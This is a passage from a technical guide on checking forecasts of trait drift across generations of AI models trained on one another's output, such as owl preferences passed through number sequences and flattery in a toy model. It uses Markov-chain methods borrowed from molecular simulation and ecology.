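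Sun and colleagues trained four small models for ten epochs and fitted exponential curves to the results. The curves explained more than 90% of the variance in uncertainty, but a curve with an adjustable start, speed and limit will fit most smooth declines, so this is weaker support than it sounds. They also tested whether the previous gap helped to predict the next change once the current gap was known. It did so significantly in one of 16 tests, about as often as chance would produce. That is consistent with the Markov property, although tests on such short runs could easily miss a moderate influence from the past.

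They suggest that developers fit the equations to "a few initial epochs" and use the result to decide how long to train. But their own fits used all ten epochs. They did not forecast later epochs from earlier ones, so they reported no prediction errors and no evidence on how many early epochs are enough.

They did test one prediction, that a fixed amount of help from a stronger model has the same final effect whenever it arrives. Final accuracy differed by only 0.5 to 2.2 points between early, late and evenly spread help. However, the help changed accuracy by only −0.8 to 3.4 points on average compared with no help, so there was little effect for timing to alter.

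Even a correct forecast of uncertainty could lead to a wrong prediction of whether accuracy rises or falls. Falling uncertainty usually went with rising accuracy, but when two of the Phi models trained on a set of harder mathematics problems, accuracy and uncertainty both fell after several epochs. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models had become confident in wrong answers.

### Would one round have been enough?

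One round gives two measurements of the solver, but fitting an exponential curve with an unknown limit takes at least three. Suppose uncertainty starts at 100 and falls to 90. Those measurements are consistent with a limit of 50 (100 − 10/0.2) if each later fall is 80% of the one before, and with a limit of about 33 if each is 85%.

Measuring the verifier as well as the solver for one round is enough to predict the solver's final uncertainty, but only if the developer already knows the final gap between the two. Suppose the solver's uncertainty falls from 100 to 90 while the verifier's falls from 60 to 56. The gap shrinks from 40 to 34, so the solver falls by 10 points for every 6 that the gap closes. At that rate, the solver will end at about 33 if the gap closes completely, but at 50 if the gap stops at 10. There is no reason to assume that the gap will close completely.

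A second round provides the third measurement, but it barely separates the two cases:

| Epoch | Solver uncertainty if the limit is 50 | If the limit is 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| 5 | 66.4 | 62.9 |
| 10 | 55.4 | 46.5 |

These speeds are realistic. For one small model, Sun and colleagues estimated a decay rate of 0.244 per epoch, which makes each fall 78% of the one before. At that speed, a developer would need very precise measurements to estimate the limit from two rounds, but estimating it from five would be much easier.

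For other loops, a developer can avoid waiting by running one generation from many different starting states. That is difficult here because the state belongs to the model itself. Models at different stages of training are the obvious substitutes, but they may not follow the same rule. When Sun and colleagues compared three versions of one small model, they estimated α at 146 for the version with the least training and 16 for the one with the most. A line fitted to single rounds from all three would mix data from different learners, and its fixed point might not be the limit for any of them.

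## Checking a forecast with a few more generations

A one-generation forecast assumes that the measured state is complete and that the rule stays fixed. The measurements behind the forecast cannot test either assumption, so a developer needs to run a few more generations before relying on it. The five steps below check the forecast with short lineages, and several can share the same runs.

### Step 1: compare two generations with the squared matrix

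If a chain has the Markov property and a fixed rule, squaring its one-generation matrix gives the transition probabilities for two generations, and cubing it gives them for three. This relation is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test compares these predictions with the transitions the developer observes over two or more generations.

Take the earlier habit with a weak and a strong form, and a developer whose test cannot tell the two apart. The developer measured a gain rate of 10% and a loss rate of 40% for newly acquired habits. For two generations, the results are:

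| Starting models | Share with the habit, from the squared matrix | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack the habit | 15% | 15% |
| Have just acquired it | 40% | 48% |

A developer who started only from models without the habit would see perfect agreement and wrongly conclude that the state was complete. Starting from models with the habit reveals the disagreement. If the one-generation rates are already known precisely, about 330 two-generation runs give an 80% chance of detecting it.

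Longer lineages also expose it, even if they all start without the habit:

| Generation | Forecast share | True share | Lineages needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0% | 15.0% | No number is enough |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.3% | 20,000 |
| 5 | 19.4% | 23.2% | 900 |
| 10 | 20.0% | 32.7% | 85 |

Comparing every entry of a large matrix is impractical because many entries rest on only a few runs. It is easier to pick a group of states and compare the predicted and observed chances of being in it at later generations. *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) describes the chance of staying in a long-lived group as a particularly hard test, because it requires good data on both exits and entries.

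### How molecular simulation uses the test

Proteins can take far longer to change shape than a computer can simulate in one run. Researchers therefore run many short simulations, divide the molecule's possible shapes into states, and estimate a transition matrix for a fixed interval called the lag time. Powers of this matrix give a forecast for much longer times. *Markov models of molecular kinetics* (Prinz, Wu and colleagues, 2011) explains how to check such a forecast.

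One of their examples is a particle that moves at random between two valleys separated by a ridge. They simulated a million steps and compared the predicted chance of finding the particle in its starting valley with the observed one. With one state per valley, the forecast was wrong for a lag of 100 steps, good for 500 and excellent for 2,000. With six states, including narrow ones around the ridge, even a lag of 100 steps gave predictions within the error bars.

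The two-state model has the same weakness as the test that merges weak and strong habits. It treats all particles in a valley alike, although one that has just crossed the ridge may soon cross back and one deep in the valley usually stays. The researchers could fix this by dividing the states more finely or using a longer lag. A developer could also divide the states more finely, or lengthen the lag by counting several generations as one step.

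Implied timescales help to choose the lag. For an eigenvalue λ estimated over a given lag,

implied timescale = −lag / ln λ

This is the time in which the corresponding distance from the end state falls to 37% of its starting value. In a Markov chain it is the same for every lag. In the earlier example of a hidden trait with λ = 0.8 and a test reliability of 0.6, the correlation between scores takes the place of the eigenvalue:

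| Lag in generations | Correlation between scores | Implied timescale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 1.4 generations |
| 2 | 0.384 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.307 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.197 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 3.6 |

The trait's true timescale is 4.5 generations, and the estimates approach it slowly from below. An estimate that keeps rising with the lag is therefore a sign of a hidden state. In the owl lineages, if the shift in activations eventually fades to zero, the retention rates that Vo and colleagues report imply a timescale of about 22 generations between generations one and five, and 66 between generations five and ten.

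A Markov chain must have constant eigenvectors as well as constant timescales, so a constant timescale alone does not prove that a chain is Markov. *Markov State Models Reveal a Two-Step Mechanism of miRNA Loading* gives an example from a human protein. When the researchers merged 480 states into seven, the implied timescales still looked right, but the merged model predicted faster changes than the simulations showed.

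Prinz and colleagues also warn against comparing only one lag with twice that lag, since a small error at short times may grow later. They recommend testing at every time for which data exist. In their setting, the test can no longer detect a poor choice of states once the system's distribution has stopped depending on its starting point, because even a poor choice gives the right stationary distribution.

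That last point does not apply to the developer in the habit example, whose forecast is furthest off in the long run, when it gives 20% and the true figure is 65%. The point holds only if the runs from each state start from the mixture of finer states found there in the long run, and the developer started only from new, weak habits. Molecular researchers deal with this by discarding the beginning of each run or by letting the molecule settle within its state first. A developer can similarly measure the loss rate in lineages that have kept the habit for several generations.

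### Step 2: start from opposite extremes

The developer next starts some lineages from models without the trait and others from models that show it strongly. In the slow two-state chain with a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the gap between the two sets should shrink by 3% per generation, from 100 percentage points to 74 after ten generations and 22 after fifty. This comparison measures how quickly the chain converges, even if the developer does not know the level it converges to.

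If the gap stops shrinking, the chain may have more than one recurrent class, or it may move between groups of states too rarely for the moves to appear in short lineages. The developer should compare whole distributions as well as averages, because averages can hide a split into two groups.

Lineages that start at opposite extremes can also meet and then keep drifting together, so the developer should check that their shared value has stopped changing before treating it as the end state.

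### Step 3: predict later generations and score the result

The developer now fits the rule to the early generations, writes down a forecast for the later ones, and compares its errors with those of simple baselines. One baseline forecasts no change after the last fitted generation, and another keeps retention constant.

The owl lineages show why both rivals are useful. Suppose a developer at generation five had to forecast generation ten:

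| Forecast for generation 10 | Answers that name an owl | Shift in activations, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| No change after generation 5 | 30% | 62% |
| Same retention as in generations 1 to 5 | 14% | 49% |
| Observed | 21% | 57.5% |

Constant retention predicts the answers slightly better than "no change" does, with an error of 7 points against 9. It is clearly worse for the activations, with an error of about 8 points against less than 5. A more complicated forecast of the activations would be worth using only if it beat "no change". Predicting "no change" also worked better than repeating the last change for successive commercial models.

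The score should average the errors over all the later generations, because a bad forecast can match the true curve at the last one by chance. The developer should also count how often the results fall inside the forecast's intervals. A forecast with small errors but intervals that are far too narrow would still give false confidence about the long run.

### Step 4: repeat with new seeds

The developer also needs to run several lineages with new random seeds, including for training the first model. Repeating only the later generations would miss failures that start with the first model, such as an owl teacher that writes too few usable number sequences.

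At generation ten, the three main owl lineages named an owl in 20%, 18% and 25% of their answers. These figures agree within sampling error. For the lineage at 20%, treating all 60 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 32%. But answers to the same question are similar, so Vo and colleagues resampled whole questions and found a wider interval of 7% to 35%.

Three lineages that agree are weak evidence about the next one. Even if a different outcome occurs in 63% of all lineages, there is a 5% chance that none of the three will show it. There is the same 5% chance of missing an outcome that occurs in 26% of lineages when ten are run, or in about 10% when thirty are run.

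### Step 5: run a control lineage without the trait

A loop may create a trait by itself, or a test may detect one that isn't there. To check for both, the developer also runs the loop from a first model that lacks the trait, keeping the prompts, filter, training settings and number of generations the same.

Vo and colleagues ran such a control, in which an untreated copy of the base model wrote the first set of number sequences. When they added the resulting model's shift in activations to the base model, the base model never named an owl. With the shifts from the owl lineages, it named one in about a fifth of its answers at the highest strength. The control ran for only two generations, so it cannot rule out a slow change that would appear by generation ten.

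They also built a decoy for another of their activation tests. The test looked for a direction that separates owls from dolphins, and the decoy used two sets of dolphin prompts instead. Models from the owl lineages gave positive readings of similar size on both, so a positive reading on the owl–dolphin test was not enough to show that a model preferred owls.

Control lineages can also serve as the low extreme in step 2. If every lineage follows the same line, next = I + s × present, the developer can cancel the intercept I by subtracting the control's score from the score of a lineage with the trait. The difference then shrinks by the factor s in each generation, whatever the end state is.

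### Growth that later reverses

A trait can grow for several generations in a loop where every eigenvalue is below 1. Suppose enthusiastic training text makes the next model both enthusiastic and flattering. Let x be a model's flattery and y its enthusiasm, each measured as the amount above its long-run level, with

next x = 0.9x + 0.5y

next y = 0.6y

Flattery does not affect enthusiasm, so the eigenvalues are simply 0.9 and 0.6, and both traits eventually return to their long-run levels. Starting with x = 1 and y = 1 gives:

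| Generation | Flattery (x) | Enthusiasm (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

This is transient growth. A developer who measured only flattery would see it rise by 40% in one generation and, if they assumed the same percentage rise every generation, would forecast a value of 29 at generation ten. Measuring a second generation would reveal the error, because the forecast for that generation is 1.96 and the actual value is 1.56.

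The developer could also have forecast the whole curve from one generation. This requires measuring both traits in starting models where they vary separately, so that the data determine all four coefficients. Compositionality followed a similar curve, rising until generation three and then falling, but nobody has yet measured the coefficients that would show whether the cause is similar.

Ecologists call a system "reactive" if some small disturbances grow before they fade. Neubert and Caswell introduced the term in 1997, and Verdy and Caswell (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of reactive ecological dynamics*, give the formula for systems that change in separate steps:

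reactivity = ln(largest singular value of the matrix)

The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which one step can multiply the combined distance from the end state, here √(x² + y²). For the flattery matrix it is 1.08, so the reactivity is 0.08. To find the greatest possible growth after t generations, the developer raises the matrix to the power t and calculates the largest singular value of the result. This value peaks at 1.14 in generation three.

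The growth depends on how strongly one trait feeds the other. For a matrix of this form with eigenvalues a and b, the combined distance can grow in one step only if the coupling, here 0.5, is greater than

√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which is 0.35 in this example. It also depends on where the loop starts. A model with no excess enthusiasm would lose flattery steadily. A model with excess enthusiasm and no excess flattery would develop flattery, which would peak at 0.88 in generation four. Verdy and Caswell found a comparable effect in a model of predators and prey, where changing only the number of predators caused the largest disturbance, which peaked 5.7 time units later.

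Lutscher (2019) points out in *Reactivity* that reactivity depends on how one measures distance, so a developer should not rely on it alone. If enthusiasm counts twice as much in the combined distance, the coupling becomes 0.25 and that distance can no longer grow. Flattery still rises by 40% from the same starting model, so a developer who cares about flattery should forecast it directly.

Alternating between training recipes can turn temporary growth into permanent growth. For example, a second recipe might swap the roles of the two traits, so that flattery feeds enthusiasm. Each recipe has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.6, so both traits would fade under either one alone. But when the developer alternates them, the traits grow by about 5% every two generations. *Non-Normal Route to Chaos* (2026) describes the general problem that growth can continue indefinitely even if every matrix in the sequence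 has all its eigenvalues below 1. The developer should therefore multiply the matrices for a full cycle and check the eigenvalues of the product.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention rises with depth | The score combines parts that fade at different speeds, or includes noise | Track the parts separately, or measure over longer gaps | Owl preference |
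| The change reverses sign | Another trait affects the measured one | Add that trait to the state and estimate the full matrix | Compositionality |
| Outcomes form two peaks | There are two attractors, or two groups that rarely mix | Forecast the share in each group, and count crossings between them | Positivity in Llama text chains |
| Results repeat in a cycle | The rule has a fixed cycle, or the developer alternates prompts or models | Count one full cycle as a generation | "Begin" and "start" |
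| Seeds disagree | Training sets are small, or the first models differ in an unmeasured way | Run more lineages, and look for the missing difference | Hopelessness; owl teachers with few usable sequences |
| The first step is unlike the rest | The first model learned from a different kind of data | Leave out that step and measure the next one | Owl text, then number sequences |

Retention could also rise because the developer changed the filter halfway through. In a restarting loop with a fixed recipe, the filter doesn't change, so a hidden state is more likely. In a continuing loop, the developer can train one new model from an early generation's weights and another from a late generation's, using the same data. If the results differ, the weights carry something the score doesn't measure.

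When no direct test can separate the hidden parts, the developer can fit a hidden Markov model. In this model, unobserved states follow a Markov chain, and each state produces the visible labels with fixed probabilities. In the habit example, the hidden states would be absent, weak and strong, and the visible labels would be "present" and "absent". *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013) recommends fitting the model at one lag, using it to predict the timescales at longer lags, and comparing the predictions with direct estimates, much as in step 1.

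### More generations or more samples

Extra one-generation samples reduce random error, but they can't correct an incomplete state. With 10,000 runs from models without the habit and 10,000 from models that have just acquired it, the two-state forecast of the long-run share would be between about 19% and 21%, but the true share is 65%. Running 85 lineages of ten generations each, 850 runs in total, would probably show that the forecast was wrong.

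More single-generation samples help more than extra generations when the developer knows the state is complete and most of the uncertainty comes from a rare event. Suppose the developer now has a test that separates weak habits from strong ones. The long-run share then depends mainly on the 2% loss rate of strong habits. If 100 lineages start without the habit and run for ten generations, about 86 of the 1,000 steps begin with a strong habit, and the developer can expect about two losses. A thousand single-generation runs that all start with a strong habit would give about twenty.

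The two plans need the same number of training runs but different amounts of time. A developer with enough computers can train all 1,000 single-generation models at once, while ten-generation lineages require ten rounds in sequence. If each round takes three days, the single-generation plan takes three days and the ten-generation plan takes 30 days.

For a text chain, both kinds of run take little compute, so the developer can do both. For a restarting loop, a sensible plan is to use part of the budget to run a few lineages from opposite extremes, apply the two-generation test, and allocate the rest based on the result. If the test passes but the forecast interval is wide, the developer should do more single-generation runs in the states that matter most. If the lineages clearly depart from the forecast, the developer should add generations or measure the missing part of the state.

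In a continuing loop, extra generations usually deserve priority, because the learner itself changes.
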